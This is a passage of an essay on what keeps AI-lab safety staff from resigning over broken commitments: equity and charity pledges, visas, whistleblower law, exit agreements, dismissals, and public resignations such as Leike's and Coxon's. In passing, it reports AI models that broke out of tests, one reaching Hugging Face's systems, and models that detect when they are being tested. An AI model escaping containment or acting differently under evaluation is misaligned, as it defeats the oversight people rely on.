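Pledging shares to charity can increase the temptation to stay for them. Anthropic adds its own shares to those that employees pledge, and about half of its staff take part. According to one employee, people who joined relatively early get a three-to-one match on up to half of their equity, and later recruits get a one-to-one match on up to a quarter.

Suppose the employee in the example has pledged part of the 6,000 shares, and Anthropic matches only shares that vest.

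| What she has pledged | What she loses by leaving | What charities lose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $526,000 | Nothing | $526,000 |
| A quarter, matched one for one | $394,000 | $263,000 | $657,000 |
| Half, matched three for one | $263,000 | $1,052,000 | $1,315,000 |

The largest pledge halves her personal loss from leaving but makes the total loss two and a half times as large. Someone who would be ashamed to stay for half a million dollars of her own might feel obliged to stay for a million that would buy mosquito nets. Because staying would feel like a matter of conscience, she may not recognise that she has a conflict of interest.

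Staying in order to donate can be reasonable. If an employee's resignation would achieve little, a million dollars for effective charities could well matter more. But the same reason for staying would apply after every breach, however serious, so she needs to decide beforehand which breaches no donation could outweigh. Zac Hatfield-Dodds has promised to ignore pledged donations as well as pay, whatever the breach.

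Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares, to which the company would add roughly $53 billion at $95 a share. All of it falls in value if the share price does, so donors have a charitable reason to dislike an expensive pause in development. A binding pledge also leaves the employee with less money to fall back on. One Anthropic employee wrote in 2025 that they had legally committed half their equity to charity and had not yet had a chance to sell any of the rest.

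### Should safety staff hold equity at all?

Readers argued about the cost of leaving in the comments on Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay about joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character. One asked why he was comfortable taking shares, and thought anyone in such a role should, as a basic precaution, make sure they would not lose a fortune by concluding that further training was unsafe.

The Anthropic employee who thought social pressures biased them much more than money did was replying to this question. They said they didn't think about their shares when they argued internally for something that would cost the company money, and that being able to direct money from the shares to good causes was worth the conflict of interest. They had considered irrevocably committing all their equity to charity or never taking possession of it, mainly so the company would have one visibly unbiased employee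 if a crisis came.

Their experience is some evidence about everyday arguments, in which an employee risks very little of their equity. It is weaker evidence about resigning, when the employee is certain to lose their unvested shares. Committing everything to charity would remove the personal gain from staying, but the employee would still have a reason to stay, because they would have more to donate.

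The critic replied that people measure AI risk so poorly that it will rarely be obvious that survival is at stake, and that even honourable people rationalise when things are ambiguous. Another commenter accepted that friends and colleagues might be a worse source of bias than shares, but concluded that people should refuse the shares and also have an explicit plan for the social bias. The reasoning seems right to me, since a second source of bias does not reduce the first.

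One commenter made a more practical argument for holding shares. An employee who owns them can tell colleagues that a pause would be bad for everyone's equity, including her own, and that they should pause anyway. The commenter thought this would work only inside the company. Outsiders struggle to tell what is in a company's interest, so they are more likely to trust someone with no stake.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and that refusing equity would go far towards removing it, though someone might also keep quiet to protect a cash salary. But he was not willing to turn the money down casually, because he wanted some of it for donations, his family, his future projects and the freedom to change careers. His best guess was that he should accept the shares for now, keep discussing it with colleagues and friends, and give them up later if he changed his mind. By then, the shares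 may be worth much more to him.

He was also unsure what the general rule should be. A company could pay its safety staff the same amount entirely in cash, so that their wealth would not depend on its success. If safety staff had to refuse equity and got nothing in its place, they would take a very large pay cut, and strong researchers who care about money might work on capabilities instead. Paying the full amount in cash looks clearly better, but an individual recruit may not be able to get it.

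Pollard reports that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who fund a lot of AI safety work and invested early in Anthropic, gave up their stake by moving it into a nonprofit to avoid profiting personally. Nobody has shown that people who give up shares then make better decisions about safety or are more willing to resign. But an employee who gives up unvested shares no longer forfeits them by leaving, so leaving costs less.

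### Savings and spending

Living below one's salary reduces the cost of leaving because it builds savings and makes them last longer. Suppose an employee takes home $200,000 a year after tax. If she spends $160,000, each year of work saves enough for three months without a job. If she spends $80,000, each year saves enough for 18 months.

In the bargaining model's first example, the employee would lose 20 by leaving and 10 by staying, so managers ignored her threat to quit. Savings that cut her loss from leaving below 10 would make the threat credible without any public promise, as long as managers knew about the savings and could not pay her to stay.

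Carlsmith planned to manage his finances so that he would be comfortable leaving Anthropic and comfortable with its shares losing value. He also owned shares in other AI companies, and acknowledged that these could distort his incentives too. An employee who wants to be independent of the industry should therefore keep her savings in assets that would hold their value if AI companies stopped building stronger models.

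Many Anthropic staff seem to have kept or increased their stake in the company. Transformer reported in early 2026 that would-be buyers were struggling to find employees willing to sell their shares. One employee believed many colleagues had used the money from earlier sales to buy more shares through their stock options, because this could greatly increase how much they could later donate. Those who did so probably became richer, but they also tied more of their wealth to the company.

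There is no good study of whether savings make lab employees more likely to keep a promise to resign. The evidence that a job offer does is slightly better, since Microsoft's promise of jobs probably helped OpenAI's staff threaten a mass departure in 2023. Someone whose quitting condition concerns the whole industry might do better to ask beforehand whether a university or nonprofit, rather than another AI company, would hire her.

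### Visas

A foreign employee's right to stay in the United States may depend on her job. Federal rules give holders of the main skilled-worker visas, including the H-1B, up to 60 days after employment ends to find a new sponsor, change to another status or leave. The period ends earlier if their permitted stay runs out first, and the government can shorten it. Recent graduates working on a student visa are usually allowed 90 days of unemployment in total.

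An H-1B holder can generally start a new job as soon as the new employer files a petition, without waiting for a decision. The best preparation is therefore to have the new employer file before she gives notice. Workers routinely do this when they change jobs, so it probably works.

The new employer can be a nonprofit. Someone with an H-1B from a company has normally been through the annual lottery and does not have to enter it again. People on some other visas, such as the L-1 for transfers within a multinational, would usually have to win an H-1B place in the lottery, unless a university or nonprofit research organisation hires them.

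This route has limits:

- A charity that mainly campaigns for regulation may not count as a research organisation.
- The nonprofit must offer a genuine skilled job at the going wage, so a stipend from a fund for people who resign would not be enough.
- Someone whose only H-1B came through an exempt employer would have to enter the lottery before moving back to an ordinary company.

In September 2025, President Trump also imposed a $100,000 fee on certain new H-1B petitions. Under the government's guidance, the fee applied mainly to workers outside the country, not to those who changed employers while lawfully in the United States. Someone who quit and left the country could therefore become very expensive for a US employer to hire. The order was to last a year unless the president extended it, so it's worth checking with an immigration lawyer whether the fee still applies.

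An employee waiting for permanent residence may have more to lose. If her employer's application is at an early stage, a new sponsor usually has to start again. Once the government has approved the employer's petition, she can normally keep her place in the queue. For people born in India, who can wait more than a decade for residence, it may make sense to delay a public threat to resign until the petition is approved. In the meantime, they could still commit privately to a less risky response, such as refusing a task, if a given condition is met.

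### Friends, status and influence

Carlsmith worried that Anthropic was absorbing too much of the AI safety community's talent, and that this could make people less willing to criticise the company. This concentration of talent also means a safety researcher who leaves on bad terms may fall out with much of her field. Her former colleagues may be her housemates or review her grant applications.

Friends outside the company can reduce the cost of leaving and tell a safety employee if her standards seem to be slipping. The evidence that they help is indirect. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people judged the lengths of lines after a group of actors had given the same wrong answer. They went along with the group only about a quarter as often when one other person answered correctly. That person was in the room and the answer was obvious, so a friend who only hears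 about a disputed release would probably have less effect.

Leaving also ends an employee's say in what the company does. At Anthropic that say may now include a formal vote, since its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special class of employee shares that have no economic value but carry a vote on certain limited matters. Preparation can do little about this loss. The loss is real if she has been changing decisions, but a list of decisions she has changed is better evidence of that than her own impression, because just attending the meetings can feel like influence.

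### Models and computing power

Some safety research is possible only inside a lab. A researcher studying how a model's goals change during training may need unfinished versions of it, details of the training data and thousands of specialised chips. If she quits, she leaves her unpublished results behind and will usually have to work with the company's public products or models that anyone can download.

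How much this costs depends on the project. If a rented chip costs $3 an hour, an experiment that needs 1,000 hours would cost $3,000, which a small grant could cover, while one that needs a million hours would cost $3 million. An employee can prepare by keeping at least one line of research that can be done on downloadable models. She will then have work to continue if she leaves, and will know from experience how much worse the work is outside the lab.

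A safety employee who leaves Anthropic may still be able to work on its safety through an outside evaluator such as METR, but METR's team inside the company is small, and Anthropic might not welcome back someone who had just resigned in protest.

### Who helps people who leave?

No fund seems to exist specifically to replace the pay of safety staff who resign over a red line. Grant-makers such as the Long-Term Future Fund have supported people moving into AI safety work, and a leaver could apply, but she would have to decide whether to resign before knowing if she would get a grant. Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit law firm, and the Signals Network, a charity, support people who disclose wrongdoing. Someone who resigns without disclosing any may not qualify for their help.

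The nonprofits most likely to hire someone who leaves a lab may come to depend on donations from her former colleagues, and some might then hesitate to employ a prominent critic of the company. METR told Transformer that it does not accept money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on donations from lab employees.

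A dedicated fund would be cheap by the industry's standards. Paying 50 people $120,000 each for a year would cost $6 million, about 0.03 percent of what Anthropic's staff have reportedly pledged to charity. To affect anyone's decision to resign, the fund would have to promise the money beforehand, which would require agreeing in advance on which reasons for resigning are good enough. It would also need donors who have no shares in the company, or who are willing to help people leave the company that made them rich.

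## What may staff say, and who protects them when they say it?

Someone who can afford to leave a lab may still not be free to explain why she left. Most of what safety staff know about their company is confidential, and some have signed agreements that forbid even criticism. An employee who has promised to speak out if her quitting condition is met should work out beforehand what she could say, to whom, and what the company could do about it.

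### Opinions, facts and secrets

An ordinary confidentiality agreement does not stop an employee from voicing an opinion such as "I no longer trust the company's leaders on safety", because it reveals no secrets. A non-disparagement agreement, which is a promise not to criticise, does forbid such statements. Even without one, she may lose her job for speaking. Most American staff work "at will", so a company can dismiss them for almost any reason the law doesn't forbid, and the constitutional right to free speech restrains only the government.

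Confidentiality agreements usually exempt facts that are already public, so an employee could point out that a published safety report leaves out a test, because anyone can check the report. Confirming a rumour is riskier, since the confirmation may itself be confidential.

Unpublished test results, security weaknesses and internal messages are usually secret, and a company can dismiss or sue someone who reveals them. Some of this secrecy also protects the public, for instance when a test result would show how to get a model to help with a biological weapon.

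Reports to an authority have the strongest protection, because the law can override a contract. Under a 2016 federal law, an employee or contractor is not liable for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It does not protect someone who wants to report a danger that breaks no law.

### OpenAI's exit papers

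Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as its models became more capable. His exit papers included a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI, and he could lose his vested equity if he didn't sign. He refused, even though the equity was worth nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

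The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox that May. People who signed could not acknowledge that the agreement existed, which had helped keep it out of public view. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Piper then published company documents, some with Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity.

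OpenAI soon told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It released them from their non-disparagement promises, except where the promise was mutual, and dropped the clause from its standard exit agreement. Former staff without a mutual promise could then criticise OpenAI, but they still had to keep its confidential information secret.

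Anthropic had paid some departing employees to sign severance agreements with similar clauses. In July 2024, after the blogger Oliver Habryka raised this publicly, a co-founder replied that Anthropic had been removing the clauses since June. He wrote that it would not enforce the old ones against people with safety concerns, and that anyone who had signed one could now say so. He said some of the earlier agreements had been unclear about whether people could disclose them, but a former employee replied that his had explicitly forbidden it. That October, Anthropic added a promise to the RSP not to use such clauses to stop people raising safety concerns.

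In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal acts. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms about risk, set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and allow open criticism as long as trade secrets are protected. They also asked companies not to punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other ways of raising concerns have failed. No major lab seems to have accepted this last request, which would matter most to someone who has promised to reveal what happened if their quitting condition is met.

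### What California protects

The main law for American lab staff is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025). California already protected any employee who had reasonable cause to believe their employer had broken the law and reported it to a government agency or a manager. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so that protection now covers an engineer outside the safety team who reports a broken safety commitment, if the commitment is in the framework.

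When staff report a danger that breaks no law, SB 53 protects only "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that this probably includes most people whose work relates to AI safety, though a court could read it more narrowly. Contractors get no protection, even though labs often use them to test models. Early drafts of the bill mentioned contractors, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

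The danger must also be specific and substantial, and it must come from a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model would have to give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. LawAI points out that a model threatening hundreds of people at different times might not qualify, and neither would a huge cyberattack that a human directed.

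A covered employee can take such a concern to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. If the company retaliates, she can sue. She has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. A judge can block the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would deter her colleagues from speaking up.

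The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is far too little to deter a large AI company. A lawsuit by the employee is a much greater threat, because she can win damages and her lawyer's fees.

SB 53 applies only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and only those with revenue above $500 million must follow a framework. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI as publicly known to meet both tests. Anthropic has published a compliance framework under the law, so it seems to regard itself as covered too. That framework is separate from Anthropic's voluntary RSP, so a breach of the RSP may not violate the text that California enforces. An employee whose red line names the RSP should check whether the compliance framework contains the same promise.

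### Other places, other rules

New York already protects employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken the law. The danger doesn't have to meet a threshold of 50 casualties. Staff generally have to try to tell their employer before going to a public body. New York's RAISE Act, which resembles SB 53, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It has no whistleblower section of its own, but it gives developers new legal duties, and staff could report breaches of them.

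The European Union's whistleblower directive has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors, job applicants and relatives who might suffer retaliation. It can also protect someone who goes to the press, if the authorities have not acted on a report within three months (six in some cases) or if the public is in imminent danger. The EU's AI Office accepts anonymous reports. An employee in San Francisco could send one, but if her employer then dismissed her, an American court would probably not enforce the directive.

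British law protects Google DeepMind's London staff when they report that someone's health or safety is in danger, even if the conduct is legal. It protects disclosures to journalists only under strict conditions.

The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect AI staff who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave these protections their best chance of a vote. Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December, and neither proposal seems to have become law.

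The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects staff at listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a manager or a federal agency. Google's staff have long had this protection, and Anthropic's gained it when the company listed in November. If Anthropic misled investors about its safety testing in a way that mattered to the value of its shares, an employee could report that under the Act.

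### Dangerous but lawful

Staff would have had little to report about most of the events described here. Anthropic followed its own procedure when it withdrew its promise to hold back unsafe models, and SB 53 allows such changes. A Google employee who thought the Pentagon contract endangered lives would also have had trouble reporting it, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

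A promise made in a speech or blog post, such as Altman's pledge on access for outside evaluators, usually has no legal force. But if the company falsely claimed to have kept a promise about catastrophic risk, that claim could be illegal even though breaking the promise was not.

Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body. She would have had to argue that the escape threatened a catastrophe large enough to meet California's threshold, and the actual incident fell far short of 50 casualties.

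### An evaluator finds a skipped test

Suppose an evaluator at a large lab in California learns that her company released a model without a biological-weapons test it had promised to run. Her protection depends on where the company made the promise and whom she tells.

| Whom she tells | What she may say | Protection if the legal framework required the test | Protection if only a blog post promised it |
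|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Everything relevant | Yes | Only if she has reasonable cause to believe there is a catastrophic danger |
| The board, through the company's anonymous channel | Everything relevant | Yes | The same |
| The Attorney General | Everything relevant, in confidence | Yes | The same |
| A journalist | Her opinions and public facts | None under SB 53 | None under SB 53 |

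Her manager is the easiest person to tell and may have a good explanation, for example that a better test replaced the old one. She should put the concern in writing, because she may later have to prove that she raised it before the company acted against her.

She is probably protected if she emails a director personally, but SB 53 does not list directors among the people she can report to. The anonymous channel is a surer way to reach them. A large developer must send her monthly updates and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except any she has accused. LawAI warns that she may use the channel if she believes in good faith that something is wrong, but she can sue over retaliation only if she also had reasonable cause to believe it. She also will not stay anonymous for long if only four people knew about the skipped test.

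The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million if the company broke its framework. An employee who reports a skipped test has a much weaker case if the company promised the test only in a blog post, because skipping a test leaves the model's danger unknown and doesn't give her reason to believe that the model is catastrophically dangerous. Her case would be stronger if earlier tests had already given worrying results. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has not broken any law.

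She could tell a journalist that she no longer trusts the company's release process. If the published safety report does not mention the test, she could point that out. But saying that the company skipped the test would probably reveal a confidential fact, and the protections California wrote for AI staff would not cover her, even if she was right and the public would want to know.

### Channels inside and advice outside

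Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all let staff report concerns anonymously. In October 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, and it has an anonymous hotline. Google has a company-wide ethics helpline but does not seem to have published a separate channel for reporting broken safety commitments. None of the three has released enough information to show how often staff use these channels for safety concerns or what happens afterwards.

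A lawyer is the safest outsider to consult because lawyers have to keep the conversation secret. The AI Whistleblower Initiative lets lab employees ask independent experts questions anonymously. Employees ask in general terms, for example whether a certain kind of test is necessary before release, so they don't have to reveal anything confidential. Psst, a nonprofit, lets tech workers store encrypted accounts of what they have seen, and its lawyers can connect people who have noticed the same problem.

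The campaigners Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that California has given employees a great moral responsibility to reveal risks but protects them too little, though the state could improve their protection by interpreting the law generously. Employees therefore have good reason to get advice before acting, especially about documents. An employee who sends secret files to her personal email to prove a breach may give the company a separate, lawful reason to dismiss her.

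### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had parted ways with three safety staff who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI told CBS News that an investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). OpenAI also alleged a pattern of misconduct.

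The three were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. A week later, all three published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. In it, they denied leaking to the press or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required.

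Each gave a different account of why they were dismissed. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was because of how he communicated with METR. Wang said she was told it was because she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department didn't. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning readable to humans. In the letter, he said he had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

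OpenAI called the matter a "significant breach of trust" and denied that it had fired the researchers for raising safety concerns, according to CNBC reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). In Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), OpenAI said it had found a number of clear violations, but it did not say what they were. It did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

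Outsiders cannot tell whose account is right, because OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without exposing more confidential information, and the three have an obvious interest in defending themselves. But they also wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while the investigation was under way. If so, even a careful employee could have had trouble telling what was allowed. They asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would help in either case.

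Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. That has not happened, and in November OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors. They also feared that former colleagues would become afraid to speak. This is harder to check, because frightened people are unlikely to say so publicly.

The case shows a limit of SB 53, which protects employees who report a danger to an authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. METR is a private organisation, so an employee who tells it about a danger is not protected. LawAI found that SB 53 does not protect outside evaluators either.

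Two earlier cases were similar. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI safety researcher, has said that OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 for sharing a planning document with three outside researchers, after he had removed anything sensitive. OpenAI has disagreed with many of his claims. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Companies do sometimes have unrelated reasons for dismissing people who have raised concerns, but the remaining staff cannot tell these cases from retaliation.

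### Does announcing a condition expose its author?

An employee who announces a quitting condition says what she would do if the company broke a promise. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who disclose a breach or danger they believe exists, and she has usually not disclosed one yet. An at-will employer could therefore dismiss her for the announcement, or keep her on but stop inviting her to the meetings where she might learn that her condition had been met.

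The wording of a condition can make this worse. In the testable condition from an earlier section, the employee promised to "say publicly that I left over skipped safety tests". If nobody outside knew about the skipped tests, saying this would disclose a confidential fact, and publishing the condition would amount to announcing a future breach of contract. She could more safely promise to report the matter to the Attorney General, resign, and say publicly that she no longer trusts the company to keep its testing commitments. This would give outsiders less information, but she could carry it out.

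An employee has a much stronger claim if she reports the breach and the company dismisses her for it than if she quits first. Courts treat most resignations as voluntary, so someone who quits can usually recover lost pay only by showing that the employer made her job intolerable. The deadline in her quitting condition should leave time to report the breach first and to spend an hour or two with a lawyer.

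There is little evidence on how often companies punish people for announcing quitting conditions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds published some of his in 2025 and was still publicly defending his interpretation of them after Anthropic rewrote the RSP in 2026. No frontier lab seems to have openly dismissed anyone for stating a quitting condition, but very few people have published one, and those who expected trouble probably kept quiet. Hatfield-Dodds also thinks well of Anthropic, so his experience may not show how a critic would be treated.

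Someone who wants only to guard her own judgement can avoid most of this risk by keeping the condition private. She could ask a lawyer instead of a friend to decide whether it has been met, since a lawyer could lawfully see confidential evidence that a friend could not.

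## What do resignations achieve once they happen?

By the time an employee resigns over a broken condition, the company has usually done what she hoped to prevent. Leaving can still help if it changes what the company does next or tells outsiders something they did not know. Six people who left OpenAI and Anthropic with public warnings between 2024 and 2026 give some idea of how often that happens. None of them seems to have published a quitting condition beforehand, so we can't learn from them whether deciding in advance helps.

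| Who left | Main objection | What the company did afterwards | What happened outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, April 2024 | He no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly | Dropped most non-disparagement terms | Current and former staff published an open letter on the right to warn |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had lost out to products | Disbanded his team and set up a safety committee | Press coverage, 6 million views |
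| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Pressure to set values aside, and a world in crisis | Nothing known | Press coverage, 1 million views |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT | Nothing known | An essay in the New York Times |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | A reckless race to superintelligence | Its chief executive called for slower progress | Over 100 million views, and replies from politicians |
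| David Robinson, OpenAI, October 2026 | A culture of trial and error | Defended its safety measures | An essay in The Atlantic |

### Specific and vague complaints

Leike led OpenAI's alignment work and, with chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2024), he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for quite some time, "until we reached a breaking point". A breaking point is almost the opposite of a red line set in advance, because a person only finds out where it is by reaching it.

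Sam Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team that month, and its board then set up a safety and security committee with Altman as a member. The committee may have been a response to Leike, but OpenAI had just begun training its next major model, which would have been a reason to create one anyway.

Kokotajlo had left a month earlier. His refusal to sign OpenAI's exit papers led to the clearest change at a company in any of the six cases, though the change also required a journalist who had documents. OpenAI could check the complaint against its own contracts and easily fix it by deleting a clause. It made no comparable change to address the larger worry that had made him resign.

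Sharma's complaint was much harder to act on. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* describes his two-page letter with footnotes and his plan to become "invisible" and study poetry. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* reports that he was proud of his work and had achieved what he hoped to at Anthropic. He was worried about AI, bioterrorism and a "whole series of interconnected crises". Gizmodo, which got no reply from Anthropic, quoted him as writing that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Anthropic could not have learned from these passages which decision to change.

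Hitzig, a research scientist, resigned the same week over OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT. She argued in an essay that ChatGPT's users had built up an "archive of human candor" and that advertising would tempt OpenAI to exploit it. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* quotes her concern about "a potential for manipulating users". OpenAI had promised to label the ads and keep them from influencing ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig expected such promises to fail because the company was "building an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules". Her essay does not seem to have led OpenAI to drop the ads.

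A specific complaint is easier to check and answer, but the company may still ignore it if the remedy is expensive. Deleting a contract clause cost little, while giving up advertising would have meant losing revenue. Complaints from people with a lot to say may still be vague, because most of the details they could give are confidential.

Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, found a detail he could share. He wrote that in three and a half years he never met a colleague with experience of making aircraft fly safely or running nuclear reactors without meltdowns. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), citing TechCrunch, relays his argument that OpenAI looks for problems after release and then improves its safeguards, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the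 models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to plan as nuclear plants or busy airports do, with several layers of protection against human error.

OpenAI replied that it was improving security and monitoring, working more with outside evaluators, and pausing training when necessary. The quoted reply did not mention anyone with the experience Robinson had looked for. OpenAI could easily hire such people, so its hiring is a good test of whether his resignation has any effect.

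### Jacob Coxon's seven posts

Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general abilities from huge amounts of data. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 in seven posts on X. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly, and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

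He criticised the two companies differently. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes his view that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that Anthropic's staff did understand the stakes, but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He also wrote that executives expressed more fear in private than in the press. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), he thought a private company should not make this decision alone, and that the remedy might include "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

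A red line about skipped safety tests would not have made Coxon leave. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected it to happen because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He was also worried that models were becoming harder to monitor and often detected when they were being tested.

He left Anthropic after only four months, two months before his first shares would have vested. He said he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation, although he still owned shares in OpenAI. paddo cites a report that he joined in July, which would mean he stayed ten weeks at most. Either way, he had little time to learn how Anthropic makes decisions, and he did not work in safety.

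Some colleagues who stayed agreed with Coxon, which made up for some of this. Besides estimating the chance of extinction, Evan Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Samuel Marks wrote that researchers could not reliably align AI systems and had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

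They know the state of alignment research better than Coxon does, but they confirmed what people at the company believe and how little assurance the science can provide, not any misconduct. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* also cautions that Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate about something unprecedented, and that many serious researchers put the chance far lower.

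### Why did so many people read them?

Coxon's first post had more than 115 million views within about a day and 169 million by 13 September. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he reached more than 100 million people overnight, which is probably an overestimate because the figures count views rather than people. The post still had about 28 times as many views as Leike's announcement, which made a similar complaint and came from a much more senior person.

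paddo thinks the replies made the difference, because earlier resignations had met with silence from inside the companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, gives more weight to the public mood. Opposition to data centres had become a majority view in February and March, and by September 64 percent of respondents in one survey thought it was not a good thing to build them rapidly. When Leike resigned in 2024, hardly anyone was tracking the subject.

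Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks a summer of hacking incidents and AI breakthroughs had made the public more likely to react to Coxon's posts. Coxon had also prepared the publicity, and The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive 18 minutes before he posted. Kokotajlo happened to appear on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day. Lambert still doubts that anyone expected the posts to spread so far.

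Luck may have mattered too. Lichtenberg describes research on "availability cascades", in which hearing a claim repeatedly makes it seem more plausible, so people repeat it and others hear it more often. A cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right. The next person to resign cannot count on a similar audience, even if she arranges an interview beforehand, because she cannot control the public mood.

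### Did Coxon cause the calls for a slowdown?

Four days after Coxon, a junior researcher, resigned, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower improvement in AI capabilities. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Many of the people involved had been moving in this direction for months, so the timing alone doesn't show that Coxon's resignation changed the company's policy.

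| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Amodei says at Davos that AI progress is going too fast |
| June | Amodei supports trying to agree on a pause |
| July | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose that their models broke out of tests, and over 1,100 lab employees sign *Pacing the Frontier* |
| August | OpenAI gives details of a two-week pause in training |
| 6 September | OpenAI's chief scientist warns against continuing at full speed |
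| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay |

Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) mentions the Davos remark, which Amodei made before even Sharma left. In June he told Good Morning America that all the relevant companies and countries would have to verifiably agree to a pause, but that "we should be willing to at least try". Fortune (2026) covered OpenAI's training pause three weeks before Coxon's posts. Two days before those posts, Jakub Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported.

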